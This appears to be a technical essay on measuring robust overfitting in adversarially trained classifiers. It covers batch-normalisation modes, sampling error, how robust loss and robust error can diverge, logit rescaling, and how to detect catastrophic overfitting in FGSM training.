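A batch normalisation layer rescales the signals inside a network by subtracting a mean from each channel and dividing by a standard deviation. In training mode, it computes both from the current batch of images. In evaluation mode, it uses running averages collected during training. The switch between modes usually controls dropout as well.

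In ordinary training, the batch statistics and the running averages nearly agree by the end, so it makes little difference whether the loss is measured in training or evaluation mode. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) reports that in adversarial training the means agreed, but the variances on some channels did not. The same weights can then give different losses on the same attacked image in the two modes.

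*Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (Awais, Shamshad and Bae, 2020) gives the best clue as to whether the loss is lower in training mode or evaluation mode. It reports that attacked images shift the inputs to batch normalisation layers, so the running averages no longer fit. Using the statistics of the batch being classified instead removed the extra vulnerability that batch normalisation causes. If the same holds for adversarially trained networks, training mode lowers the logged loss and makes the gap too large, which works against the effects of augmentation and changing weights.

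I expect the effect to be smaller in adversarial training, because the running averages come mostly from attacked images. In Rice and colleagues' code, each batch passes through the network 13 times in training mode, and every pass updates the averages. Ten passes compute the attack, one evaluates the finished perturbation, one computes the training loss, and the remaining pass is the only one that uses clean images.

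A more basic drawback of training mode is that the statistics come from the whole batch, so the loss on one image depends on which other images share its batch and on how the attack has changed them. The robust loss of a single image is then not well defined, and the average can vary with the batch size. Evaluation mode avoids this and should be used for both subsets. Computing the loss on the same attacked training images in both modes shows how much the mode matters for a particular model.

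In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) tested a related choice, whether the network runs in training or evaluation mode while the attack generates training examples. Rice and colleagues use training mode, and the original TRADES code uses evaluation mode. Pang and colleagues trained six architectures on CIFAR-10 both ways. Evaluation mode raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points in every architecture. Robust accuracy under PGD-10 changed by −0.56 to +0.06 points, too little to distinguish from noise in single runs. Because the models were trained separately, these results don't measure how far the two modes differ at the same weights. The change in clean accuracy suggests that a paper should state the mode, since it affects the clean error that readers will compare.

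### An example protocol

Stutz and colleagues use a weaker attack for training than for evaluation. They train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD-7 for 150 epochs. They estimate robust loss by running PGD-20 with 10 random restarts on the first 1,000 test images and keeping the perturbation with the highest loss for each image. They estimate robust error on the same images with AutoAttack, and use the last 500 test images for early stopping.

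Stutz, Hein and Schiele train on all 50,000 training images and use the first 1,000 for any evaluation on training data, as described in *Supplementary Material for Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*. They save a checkpoint every five epochs and choose among these using PGD-7 with five restarts. Their plotted training curves also come from PGD-7, so the heights of these curves are not comparable with the robust losses in their main results.

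Their baseline model shows why training and test images need the same attack. Under PGD-20, its robust error was 61.0% on test images and 8.4% on training images, a gap of 52.6 points. With the AutoAttack figures given earlier, 62.8% and 10.7%, the gap is almost the same, at 52.1 points. Using AutoAttack for the test images and PGD-20 for the training images would give a gap of 54.4 points, and swapping the two attacks would give 50.3.

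This protocol takes its early-stopping images from the test set. If the data allow it, a validation set held out from the training data would be better because it would leave the test set untouched. A random draw would also be better than taking the first 1,000 images, since the file may be sorted by class or source.

### Sampling error, epochs and seeds

A subset of images gives only an estimate of the error on all possible images. If the true robust error is $p$ and the subset has $n$ images, the standard error of the estimate is

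$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At a robust error of 50%, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 images, 0.5 points for 10,000, and 2.2 points for the 500 images that Stutz and colleagues use for early stopping. Estimates usually fall within two standard errors of the true value, so a measured error of 50% on 1,000 images is compatible with a true error between about 47% and 53%.

Robust loss has no such formula, because the loss on an individual image can take any positive value. The standard error of the mean robust loss is the standard deviation of the individual losses divided by $\sqrt{n}$. For example, if the standard deviation is 2, the standard error on 1,000 images is about 0.06.

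The standard error of the gap combines the standard errors of the two subsets. If the robust error is 50% on 1,000 test images and 10% on 1,000 training images, the standard errors are 1.6 and 0.9 points, so the standard error of the gap is $\sqrt{1.6^2 + 0.9^2} \approx 1.8$ points.

A change between two checkpoints is easier to measure, provided the images stay the same. Suppose the later checkpoint misclassifies $b$ images that the earlier one got right, and gets $c$ images right that the earlier one misclassified. The change in robust error is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is

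$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

With $n = 1{,}000$, $b = 130$ and $c = 50$, robust error rises by 8 points, with a standard error of 1.3 points. Two separate draws of 1,000 images would give a standard error of about 2.2 points. The smaller standard error is the reason to keep the subsets fixed in step 2 and record results image by image in step 5.

Variation between epochs is separate from sampling error. In the log described above, test robust accuracy from epoch 43 to epoch 48 was 44.7%, 46.9%, 45.2%, 47.0%, 46.8% and 45.2%. The 10,000 test images were the same each time, so nearly all of this variation comes from changes in the weights, with a little from the attack's random starts. A larger test set would not remove it. After the learning rate fell to 0.01, accuracy changed by at most 1.6 points from one epoch to the next.

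The ± values that Rice and colleagues report measure the spread over the last five epochs of one run, when the learning rate is very low and the model barely changes. Their final robust error is 51.4 ± 0.41% on CIFAR-10 and 62.5 ± 0.09% on CIFAR-100 with $\ell_2$ attacks. The ±0.09 is much smaller than the full uncertainty, because the sampling error on 10,000 test images alone is about 0.5 points.

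Neither figure includes the variation between training runs. The random seed determines the initial weights, the order of the images, their augmentation and the attack's starting points, so a different seed gives a different model. Even the same seed may not reproduce a run. Two of the logs in *robust overfitting* have the same seed and the same settings until epoch 60, yet their test robust accuracies after the first epoch were 26.4% and 25.2%. Over the next eleven epochs they differed by up to 0.4 points. Small rounding differences in GPU arithmetic are a likely cause. Runs with different seeds should vary more, so showing that one method beats another by a point requires running each with several seeds.

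### What the measurement costs

We can measure compute in gradient passes, each of which sends one image forward through the network and the gradient back. PGD-20 on 1,000 training and 1,000 held-out images takes 2,000 × 20 = 40,000 passes. An epoch of PGD-10 training on 50,000 images takes 11 passes per image, or 550,000 passes. Measuring both curves after every epoch therefore adds about 7% to the compute used for training, and measuring them every five epochs adds about 1.5%.

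The logged times support this way of counting. PGD-10 on all 10,000 test images takes 100,000 passes, 18% as many as a training epoch. In the run above, each epoch took about 277 seconds to train and 52 seconds to test, so testing took 19% as long as training.

Each restart repeats the whole attack, so ten restarts of PGD-20 on 2,000 images take 400,000 passes, as many as an epoch of the PGD-7 training that Stutz and colleagues use. It makes sense to compute the curves with a single start and use restarts only for a few checkpoints, such as the best and the last. The curves and the final figures then come from different attacks, so they belong in separate plots or tables.

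### New examples, new attacks and new classes

So far, "held-out" has meant new images from the same classes, under the same attack as in training. Some studies hold out something else, so their curves measure different things.

Zhu and Rao (2023), in *Exploring Robust Overfitting for Pre-trained Language Models*, adversarially trained BERT, a language model already trained on large amounts of text, to classify film-review sentences from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative. Words cannot change by a small amount, so the attack perturbs the vectors that represent them inside the model. With three training methods, the robust training loss fell to nearly zero within a few epochs, while the robust loss on test sentences only rose. A test curve like this has no visible minimum when the first measurement comes after a full epoch. Measuring several times within the first epoch would be better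 for a pre-trained model that fits its data this quickly.

Zhu and Rao then ran PGD-10 again on the training sentences, with new random starts. The loss stayed small for two of the methods but gradually rose for the third, InfoBERT, though it remained below 0.8. This rise did not appear in the loss recorded during training, which is another reason to re-evaluate the training set instead of relying on the log.

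Zhu and Rao also attacked the training sentences with up to 30 steps. Beyond the 10 steps used in training, the loss rose sharply and accuracy fell, and they concluded that the models had overfit to the training attack. This experiment tests the models on a new attack, since they had already seen all the sentences. But Zhu and Rao treat additional steps as larger perturbations, and any model does worse when the attacker may change the input more, which weakens their conclusion. To isolate the effect of a new attack, the perturbation limit has to stay fixed while the number of steps or the algorithm changes.

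*Learning What Not to Learn* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) held out whole classes. It used CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with short text descriptions of the possible classes. Adversarial prompt tuning freezes the model and trains only a few vectors that replace the words around the class name. The description still contains the class name, so the tuned prompt also works for classes absent from training.

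On Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects and animals, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, robust loss stayed stable or fell during training on test images of the training classes but rose on new classes. This model does not show robust overfitting by the definition used for CIFAR-10, and Chen and colleagues call the pattern "robust generalization overfitting" to distinguish it.

The levels of these two curves are not comparable, since one set of classes may be harder to tell apart than the other. Their changes over time are more informative. A rise in robust loss on the new classes could still mean that the prompt is getting worse at recognising them even without an attack. Chen and colleagues therefore also plotted robust loss minus clean loss. This difference stayed nearly constant on the training classes and grew on the new ones, so at least part of the rise is a loss of robustness.

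They explain this by arguing that the prompt learns shortcuts, features that resist attack on the training classes but do not transfer to new ones. They illustrate this with an artificial two-dimensional problem. One feature keeps its meaning for the new classes, while the other separates the training classes more widely but reverses its meaning for the new ones. Standard adversarial prompt tuning relies mostly on the second feature and has a robust accuracy of 0% on the new classes. But a classifier that relies on a reversed feature would misclassify most of the new points even without an attack, so the example is a better illustration of a general failure to transfer than of a specific loss of robustness.

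## Reading robust loss together with robust error

Robust loss can rise while robust error falls, even when both are measured with the same attack on the same held-out images. Robust error depends only on which class gets the highest probability, but robust loss also changes when the model becomes more or less confident without changing any prediction.

### Two checkpoints that disagree

Suppose checkpoint A classifies half of the attacked images correctly and gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 on each of them. On the other half it gives the correct class 0.2. Its robust loss is

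$$0.5\,(-\ln 0.6) + 0.5\,(-\ln 0.2) = 0.5 \times 0.51 + 0.5 \times 1.61 = 1.06$$

Checkpoint B, from later in the same run, classifies 52% correctly with a probability of 0.9 and gives the correct class only 0.01 on the remaining 48%:

$$0.52\,(-\ln 0.9) + 0.48\,(-\ln 0.01) = 0.52 \times 0.11 + 0.48 \times 4.61 = 2.27$$

Robust error improves from 50% to 48%, while robust loss more than doubles. On the images B gets right, the loss falls from 0.51 to 0.11. But its mistakes are far more confident, and they make up 98% of its total loss. Because the loss is logarithmic, raising the correct class's probability from 0.6 to 1 reduces the loss by only 0.51, while lowering it from 0.2 toward 0 increases the loss without limit.

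### Losses above the level of uniform guessing

Stutz and colleagues conclude that robust loss overfits more severely than robust error. In a network they trained, robust loss on test images rose from 1.53 to 3.91 (a factor of 2.6) between the early-stopped checkpoint and the last one, while robust error rose from 54.6% to 62.8% (a factor of 1.15).

The loss of uniform guessing is a useful reference level because no attack can change it. It equals $\ln K$ for $K$ classes, which is 2.3 for CIFAR-10, 4.6 for CIFAR-100 and 6.9 for ImageNet. A loss of 4 is therefore worse than uniform guessing on CIFAR-10 but better on the other two.

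Guessing uniformly among the ten classes gives a loss of 2.3 and an error of 90%. Under attack, the final network has a higher loss, 3.91, but a lower error, 62.8%. Judged by loss alone, guessing would look better than the network. A mean loss of 3.91 corresponds to a geometric mean probability of 2% for the correct class, and confident mistakes pull that mean down.

Stutz and colleagues found that, on average across their models, reductions in robust loss had little effect on robust error when the loss was above about 2.3, but came with clear improvements below that. For example, training with a batch size of 16 ended with a loss of 2.78 and an error of 59.0%, while changing the network's activation function to MiSH gave a much higher loss, 3.65, and almost the same error, 59.8%.

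Part of the reason is that a model always misclassifies an image whose loss is above $\ln K$, so cutting that loss from 6 to 3 makes the mistake less confident but doesn't correct it. The average loss over many images has no such exact threshold. Checkpoint B has an average loss of 2.27 and still gets more than half of the images right, and a model could correct many mistakes while its average stayed above 2.3. The bend at 2.3 is a pattern in one set of CIFAR-10 models, so $\ln K$ is better used as a rough guide.

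A lower robust loss did not always come with a lower robust error. With a constant learning rate of 0.05, the final loss was 1.92, half that of the main run, but the error was practically the same, at 62.9%. With a constant rate of 0.005, the loss was 3.65, also below the main run's, but the error was 6.4 points higher.

The choice of attack can also make robust loss and robust error disagree on a single model. On the final network of the main run, AutoAttack caused slightly more errors than PGD-20, but the average loss on its images was only 0.99, compared with 3.91 for PGD-20. The loss was lower because AutoAttack stops attacking an image once the network misclassifies it.

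### Label smoothing and label noise

Label smoothing and label noise, two remedies for overfitting, make a good test case because they have nearly the same training objective but different effects on robust error. Label smoothing changes the target for the correct class from 1 to $1-\tau$ and divides $\tau$ equally among the other classes. Label noise keeps one-hot targets but, in every batch, assigns random labels drawn from all the classes to a fraction $\tau$ of the images. Stutz and colleagues applied both only to the weight update and ran the training attack against the true labels.

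Cross-entropy is linear in the target. If $t_k$ is the target for class $k$ and $p_k$ the predicted probability, then averaging over the random labels gives

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_k t_k \ln p_k\Big] = -\sum_k \mathbb{E}[t_k]\, \ln p_k$$

so label noise has the same expected loss as smoothing with the average target. With ten classes and $\tau = 0.3$, a randomly drawn label is correct a tenth of the time, and the average target for the correct class is 0.73. Smoothing with $\tau = 0.3$ sets it to 0.70.

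The table gives the results on CIFAR-10. Loss comes from PGD-20 and all the errors come from AutoAttack.

| Training | Final test robust loss | Final test robust error | Early-stopped test robust error | Final training robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.91 | 62.8% | 54.6% | 10.7% |
| Smoothing, $\tau=0.1$ | 2.48 | 61.0% | 55.0% | 8.5% |
| Smoothing, $\tau=0.2$ | 2.26 | 62.4% | 54.6% | 7.8% |
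| Smoothing, $\tau=0.3$ | 2.12 | 61.2% | 54.0% | 8.0% |
| Noise, $\tau=0.1$ | 2.22 | 60.8% | 55.0% | 17.5% |
| Noise, $\tau=0.3$ | 1.62 | 56.2% | 55.5% | 30.0% |
| Noise, $\tau=0.5$ | 1.59 | 55.4% | 55.4% | 45.5% |

Smoothing with $\tau = 0.3$ cuts the final loss by almost half but lowers the error by only 1.6 points, which is within the sampling error of 1,000 test images. Noise with the same $\tau$ lowers the error by 6.6 points.

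Smoothing could have nearly all of its effect on the loss by capping the network's confidence, with hardly any change in which images the network gets wrong. A model that always gives probability $1-\tau$ to its chosen class and divides the rest equally among the other nine classes has a loss of $-\ln(1-\tau)$ on every correct image and $-\ln(\tau/9)$ on every mistake. For $\tau = 0.3$ these are 0.36 and 3.40, and at the smoothed network's PGD-20 error of 59.4% they average to 2.17, close to the measured loss of 2.12. For $\tau = 0.1$ the same calculation gives 2.72, against a measured 2.48.

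Label noise also limits how well the network fits the attacked training images. The network trained with $\tau = 0.3$ noise still misclassified 30.0% of them, while the smoothed networks fit them at least as well as the baseline. Since the expected losses under noise and smoothing are so similar, the most likely cause is that the noisy labels change randomly from batch to batch, as Stutz and colleagues tentatively suggest. But the benefit appears only late in training; at the early-stopped checkpoints, noise with $\tau = 0.3$ was no better than smoothing or the baseline.

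### Why held-out loss keeps growing in a linear model

With a linear classifier, held-out loss can grow without limit while held-out error stays the same. Suppose the classes are $y = \pm 1$, the score is $w \cdot x$, and the loss is the logistic loss $\ln(1 + e^{-y\,w\cdot x})$, which is cross-entropy for two classes. If some $w$ classifies every training example correctly, doubling it changes no prediction but lowers the loss on every training example. The training loss therefore has no minimum, and gradient descent keeps lengthening the weight vector.

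The growth is slow. Let $r$ be the smallest value of $y\,(w\cdot x)$ on the training set. Once $r$ is large, the gradient of the loss is proportional to $e^{-r}$, so after $t$ updates

$$\frac{dr}{dt} \propto e^{-r} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad r \approx \ln t$$

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved the full result,

$$w(t) = \hat w \ln t + \rho(t)$$

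where $\hat w$ points in the direction that separates the training data with the widest margin, scaled so that the closest training examples have a score of 1. The remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets. The training loss then falls like $1/t$. But if a held-out example lies on the wrong side, with $y\,(\hat w \cdot x) = -a$, its loss is

$$\ln\big(1 + e^{a \ln t}\big) \approx a \ln t$$

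A single such example makes the average held-out loss grow without limit, although it adds the same amount to the error at every checkpoint.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, analysed the adversarial version. An $\ell_2$ attack on a linear classifier moves each example straight towards the boundary and lowers its score by $\varepsilon\|w\|$. Let $\gamma$ be the largest distance that a boundary can keep from all the training examples at once. If $\varepsilon < \gamma$, the robust training loss approaches zero only as the weights grow to infinity. If $\varepsilon > \gamma$, no boundary can withstand the attack on every training example, and a finite weight vector minimises the loss. In the first case, Li and colleagues show that, apart from constants and a much smaller term, the weights grow at least as fast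 as

$$\|w(t)\| \gtrsim \frac{\ln t}{\gamma - \varepsilon}$$

Their proof uses the exponential loss, and they state that it extends to the logistic loss.

The behaviour of held-out robust loss follows from this. Take a held-out example at distance $m$ from the final boundary, on the correct side. After the attack its score is about $\|w\|(m - \varepsilon)$. If $m < \varepsilon$, the attack succeeds, and the robust loss grows at least roughly like

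$$\frac{\varepsilon - m}{\gamma - \varepsilon}\,\ln t$$

With $\gamma = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $m = 0.3$, the coefficient of $\ln t$ is 0.4, so the robust loss on this example rises by about 1.8 between updates 1,000 and 100,000. Its clean loss falls towards zero over the same period, because the example is classified correctly without an attack and its score keeps growing. In this model, robust training loss and clean loss can therefore both fall while held-out robust loss rises and held-out robust error stays the same.

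### What carries over to deep networks

In an ordinary deep network, the same divergence between loss and error appears in practice. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on clean CIFAR-10 images for 4,000 epochs without regularisation:

| Epoch | Weight norm | Training loss | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.77 | 9.1% |
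| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 1.18 | 8.9% |

Validation loss more than doubled while the network made fewer mistakes. Stopping training when the validation loss began to rise would have produced a less accurate network.

Parts of the linear result extend to deep networks. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) covers homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^L$. An $L$-layer ReLU network without bias terms is one example. In clean training, the weight norm of these networks grows like $(\ln t)^{1/L}$, so the output can again grow like $\ln t$. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in a wider class that includes networks with residual connections, the weights also grow without limit and settle in direction. For adversarial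 training, *Implicit Bias of Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Lyu and Zhu) proves that the weights of homogeneous networks approach a direction that satisfies the first-order conditions for the widest margin on adversarial examples.

These theorems describe the weights after the network has fitted its training set, and typical adversarial training never gets that far. Lyu and Li's result applies once the summed training loss falls below about $\ln 2$, which for 50,000 images is an average of 0.000014 per image. Stutz and colleagues' baseline ended with an average robust training loss of 0.19. It also used weight decay, which stops the weights from growing indefinitely, and a learning rate that fell three times.

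In a network with batch normalisation, the weight norm is a poor measure of confidence. When Stutz and colleagues multiplied the weights of every convolutional layer by 0.5 and by 2, the network's PGD-20 error stayed within 0.1 points, because the normalisation layers cancelled the change. It is better to record the logits, the raw class scores from which the network computes its probabilities. Growth in proportion to $\ln t$ is therefore only an analogy for deep adversarial training, but a network can still keep lowering its training loss by becoming more confident, which raises the loss on its confident mistakes.

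Growing confidence also can't explain why robust error rises. In the linear model, the decision boundary converges, and so does the error. Lyu and Li found that longer clean training made their networks more robust to $\ell_2$ perturbations on both training and test images. The 8.2-point rise in the baseline's robust error must come from its decision boundaries moving.

### Rescaling the logits

Write $z_k$ for the logit of class $k$. The softmax function converts logits to probabilities:

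$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Multiplying all the logits by a positive number $s$ doesn't change the predicted class for any input, so the same perturbations fool the model and the exact robust error is unchanged. But the loss can change a lot. A large $s$ pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1, which makes the loss on misclassified inputs high, while $s$ near zero brings the loss on every input close to $\ln K$, where $K$ is the number of classes.

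Robust loss and robust error rank two publicly released CIFAR-10 models evaluated by Stutz and colleagues in opposite order. The first model has a slightly lower robust error under AutoAttack (45.8% against 46.4%) but a much higher robust loss (1.98 against 1.19). Their clean errors are also close, at 14.9% and 15.1%, but their clean losses are 1.84 and 0.55. The first model classifies 85% of clean images correctly with a loss not far below that of uniform guessing, which suggests that its logits are very small.

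Rescaling can also weaken a gradient attack, which can change the *measured* robust error even though the exact robust error stays the same. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logits is $p_k$ for each wrong class $k$ and $p_y - 1$ for the correct class $y$. If the correct logit exceeds the others by more than about 100, the probabilities of the wrong classes are too small for single precision and round to zero. The gradient and its sign are then exactly zero, so PGD stays where it started. This is one form of gradient masking, in which a model appears robust because the attack has no useful gradient to follow.

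Very small logits cause a milder problem. In that case

$$-\ln p_y \approx \ln K - z_y + \frac{1}{K}\sum_j z_j$$

so the attack raises the average logit relative to the correct one. To change the prediction, it would do better to concentrate on the strongest wrong class. This may be part of the reason why PGD-20 found a robust error of only 36.6% for the first released model, 9.2 points below the AutoAttack figure. For the second model the difference was 2.3 points.

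Because the exact error doesn't depend on $s$, running the same attack with the logits multiplied by several values of $s$, such as 0.1, 1 and 10, is a simple test of the attack. If the measured error changes by more than the random starts can explain, the attack is missing some adversarial examples at one or more of these scales.

### Temperature scaling as a check

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number $T$, chosen to minimise the loss on validation data. It is normally used to correct a classifier's confidence, but it can also help separate a rise in robust loss caused by overconfidence from one with other causes. One can fit a separate $T$ for each checkpoint and plot the loss after rescaling. Any part of the rise that disappears was caused by the scale of the logits.

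When $T$ is fitted this way, the loss on the validation images can't exceed $\ln K$, because a very large $T$ makes any classifier's predictions nearly uniform. If the baseline's final loss of 3.91 was measured on validation images, rescaling would reduce it by at least 1.6. The early-stopped loss of 1.53 might also fall, so finding out how much of the rise remains after rescaling would require measurements at both checkpoints.

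Checkpoints A and B show that scale is not always the whole explanation. The comparison assumes that both checkpoints divide the remaining probability equally among the other classes on the images they get right. It also assumes that, on its mistakes, A gives 0.4 to the winning class, 0.2 to the correct class and 0.05 to each of the other eight, while B gives 0.91 to the winning class and 0.01 to every other class, including the correct one. With the attacked images held fixed, the best temperature for B is about 2, which lowers its loss from 2.27 to 1.76. The best for A is about 0.6, which lowers its loss from 1.06 to 0.86. B still has the higher loss, although it makes fewer mistakes. When A is wrong, it ranks the correct class second, while B ranks it no higher than any other losing class, and no single temperature can change these rankings.

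The check has some practical requirements:

- $T$ should be fitted on *attacked* validation images. A network that is right on 80% of clean images and 39% of attacked ones needs much lower confidence on the attacked ones, so a temperature fitted on clean images will leave it overconfident under attack.
- The attack has to run again after rescaling. With more than two classes, the perturbation with the highest loss can depend on $T$, so the loss on the old attacked images may be too low for the rescaled model. The fit and the attack may need a few rounds.

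Fitting the temperature takes almost no computation once the logits are saved, so most of the computation goes into repeating the attack. Temperature scaling is only a diagnostic here, because it changes no predictions and so can't recover lost robust accuracy.

### Which curve to rely on

Robust loss can give an earlier warning than robust error. If the probability of the correct class on an attacked image falls from 0.8 to 0.5 and that of the next most likely class rises to 0.45, the loss rises from 0.22 to 0.69 while the error stays the same. If further training continued this trend, the model would misclassify the image. Loss also distinguishes a near miss from a confident mistake, which matters if a system passes uncertain cases to a person or combines the probabilities with other evidence. However, a few extreme images can move the average loss. If the loss on one image in 1,000 rises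 from 5 to 25, the mean rises by 0.02.

Robust error is the more direct measure when a system acts only on the top class, as most image classifiers do. An attacker who wants a wrong answer gains nothing from making the model more confident in it. Logit scale also doesn't affect robust error unless it causes the attack to fail, so robust error is safer for comparing models trained with different losses or targets. A rise in robust loss without a rise in robust error still counts as robust overfitting under the usual definition, but it is a weaker finding than a rise in both, and a paper should state which occurred.

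Loss and error also need to be measured at the same attack budget $\varepsilon$ before they can be called inconsistent. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* reports that two models trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, had similar mean losses under attacks with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ (0.388 and 0.440) but very different robust accuracies under attacks with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ (8.35% and 68.24%). At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, their accuracies were also similar (72.98% and 75.26%).

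## Checking that the attack is strong enough

A robust loss curve describes a model's resistance to one particular attack, and that attack can become less effective as the weights change. Write $s(t) = L(t) - \hat L(t)$ for the attack's shortfall at checkpoint $t$. Between two checkpoints,

$$\Delta \hat L = \Delta L - \Delta s$$

A constant shortfall lowers the whole curve without changing its shape, but a growing shortfall can hide a rise in the true loss. For example, if the true held-out loss rises from 1.5 to 1.8 while the shortfall grows from 0.1 to 0.5, the measured loss falls from 1.4 to 1.3.

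Training can widen the gap between the loss the attack finds and the worst-case loss. Each weight update lowers the loss on the perturbations the attack found, and it can do this just as well by making the attack miss higher-loss perturbations as by making the model robust.

### How single-step training collapses

The extreme case is catastrophic overfitting, a term Wong and colleagues introduced after seeing it in training with the one-step attack FGSM. FGSM uses the full perturbation budget in its single step. This gives the worst perturbation if the gradient is the same everywhere within the budget, but the result can be far from the worst if the loss surface is curved.

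Suppose that, along the FGSM direction, an image's loss is 0.5 with no perturbation, 3.0 at 4/255 and 0.2 at 8/255. FGSM steps straight to the edge of the budget at 8/255, where the loss is 0.2. PGD, with steps of 2/255, reaches the peak of 3.0 at 4/255. The FGSM training loss therefore can't distinguish this model from a robust one. Wong and colleagues found that PGD's perturbations did tend to lie further inside the budget in real collapsed models than in healthy ones.

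Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as its robustness collapsed at a budget of 8/255. At first, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. They also measured gradient alignment, the cosine between the loss gradients at an image and at a random point within the budget, which equals 1 when the loss is linear in that region. Gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch.

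These figures come from test images, so measuring both curves with FGSM would have shown a dramatic improvement in held-out robustness, even with identical settings for the two subsets. Using held-out images protects against this failure only if the attack is also stronger than the one used in training.

Catastrophic overfitting doesn't show up in the clean curve or the training loss either. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a model's weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan also measured loss and accuracy along a straight line from a running average of past weights, which stayed robust, to the collapsed weights. Along this line, the training loss, with the attack recomputed at each point, stayed within 7.5% of its usual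 level, while PGD-10 accuracy lost 69% to 77% of its value. Because the training loss is so flat, training does almost nothing to move the weights back toward the average.

A collapse can happen even in a shallow network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters, one of which had become an edge detector that amplifies pixel noise. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They couldn't trace the collapse to particular filters in deep networks.

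### Detecting a collapse

Wong and colleagues detect a collapse by running PGD-5 on a single minibatch of training images after each epoch. Training images are enough because the collapse affects them too. With 128 images and an accuracy of 40%, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, so a fall to zero is easy to detect. The check takes 640 gradient passes, less than 1% of an epoch of FGSM training.

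In their experiments, FGSM training without a random start ended with a PGD accuracy of 0.0%. Stopping at the first sign of collapse raised this to 38.9%, compared with 50.7% for PGD-7 training with the same speed-ups.

A probe that is too weak can miss the collapse. In Pan's runs, accuracy under three PGD steps of 2/255 rose to 86% during the collapse, even though PGD-10 broke the model. Three such steps move a pixel by at most 6/255, which is less than the perturbation budget. Ten steps on one minibatch are safer and still take very little compute.

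Pan found that the collapse took about 75 batches, so a log with one entry per epoch shows it as a sudden drop. More frequent measurements gave some warning, because the cosine between the FGSM direction and a PGD direction fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before the collapse. The difference between FGSM and PGD accuracy predicted the collapse poorly, since healthy runs sometimes had differences of 15 points.

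Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, propose a warning signal that needs no PGD attack. Their measure, PertAlign, is the cosine between the input gradient $g$ where the FGSM step starts and the input gradient where it ends. For a small step of size $\alpha$ in direction $v$, the second gradient is about $g + \alpha Hv$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. Only the part of $Hv$ perpendicular to $g$ turns the gradient, which gives

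$$1 - \text{PertAlign} \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\frac{\|(Hv)_\perp\|^2}{\|g\|^2}$$

FGSM training already computes the first gradient, and extending the weight update's backward pass to the input gives the second. In one reported run, PertAlign began to drop at batch 3,775, and FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly diverged around batch 3,825. A program could change the step size automatically within those 50 batches, but a person reading epoch logs could not react in time.

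They also ran FGSM at several perturbation sizes on a collapsed model trained at 8/255. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but was unexpectedly high at 6/255. True robust accuracy cannot rise with $\varepsilon$, because a larger budget includes every smaller perturbation. If measured accuracy rises, the attack must be missing adversarial examples at the larger size.

Pan defines collapse by three conditions on validation accuracy, which can be applied to existing logs. PGD-10 accuracy must drop by more than 30 points in one epoch and stay below 10% for the next three epochs, while FGSM accuracy remains above 30%. This rule misses short collapses. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes an FGSM run that collapsed several times and recovered each time through a few batches of PGD training.

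Frequent probes can also alter the run they monitor. Pan found that adding measurements between batches changed which random seeds led to collapse, because the measurements changed the stream of random numbers. Giving the probes their own random number generator should prevent this.

### Robust overfitting without a collapse

Rice and colleagues saw both kinds of overfitting in FGSM training on CIFAR-10. They used a random start and first tried the step size of 10/255 that Wong and colleagues recommend. That step size had worked in 30-epoch runs but eventually led to a collapse in their longer runs. A step size of 7/255 avoided the collapse, but robust test error still rose from 53.7% at the best checkpoint to 59.8% at the end.

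Robust overfitting therefore doesn't depend on the model having found a way to defeat the training attack. The two failures look different in the measurements:

| Measurement | Catastrophic overfitting | Robust overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images, training attack | accuracy jumps | loss or error rises |
| Training images, stronger attack | accuracy falls to near zero | accuracy stays high |
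| Usual pace | within an epoch or two | over many epochs |

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also found that robustness on test images can fall without a collapse. They added a penalty that keeps gradients aligned, which prevented a collapse for up to 200 epochs, but training for more than 30 epochs still made the model slightly less robust on those images.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion conclude that the random start helps mainly by making the average perturbation smaller. A smaller step probably helps because the loss is closer to linear over a shorter distance. Wong and colleagues had suggested that random starts work by making the perturbations more varied. But when Andriushchenko and Flammarion restricted PGD-10 training to perturbations with every pixel at the edge of the budget, robust accuracy barely changed (50.6% against 50.5%). FGSM with no random start and a step of 7/255 also did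 about as well as the recommended random-start version (45.4% against 45.6%).

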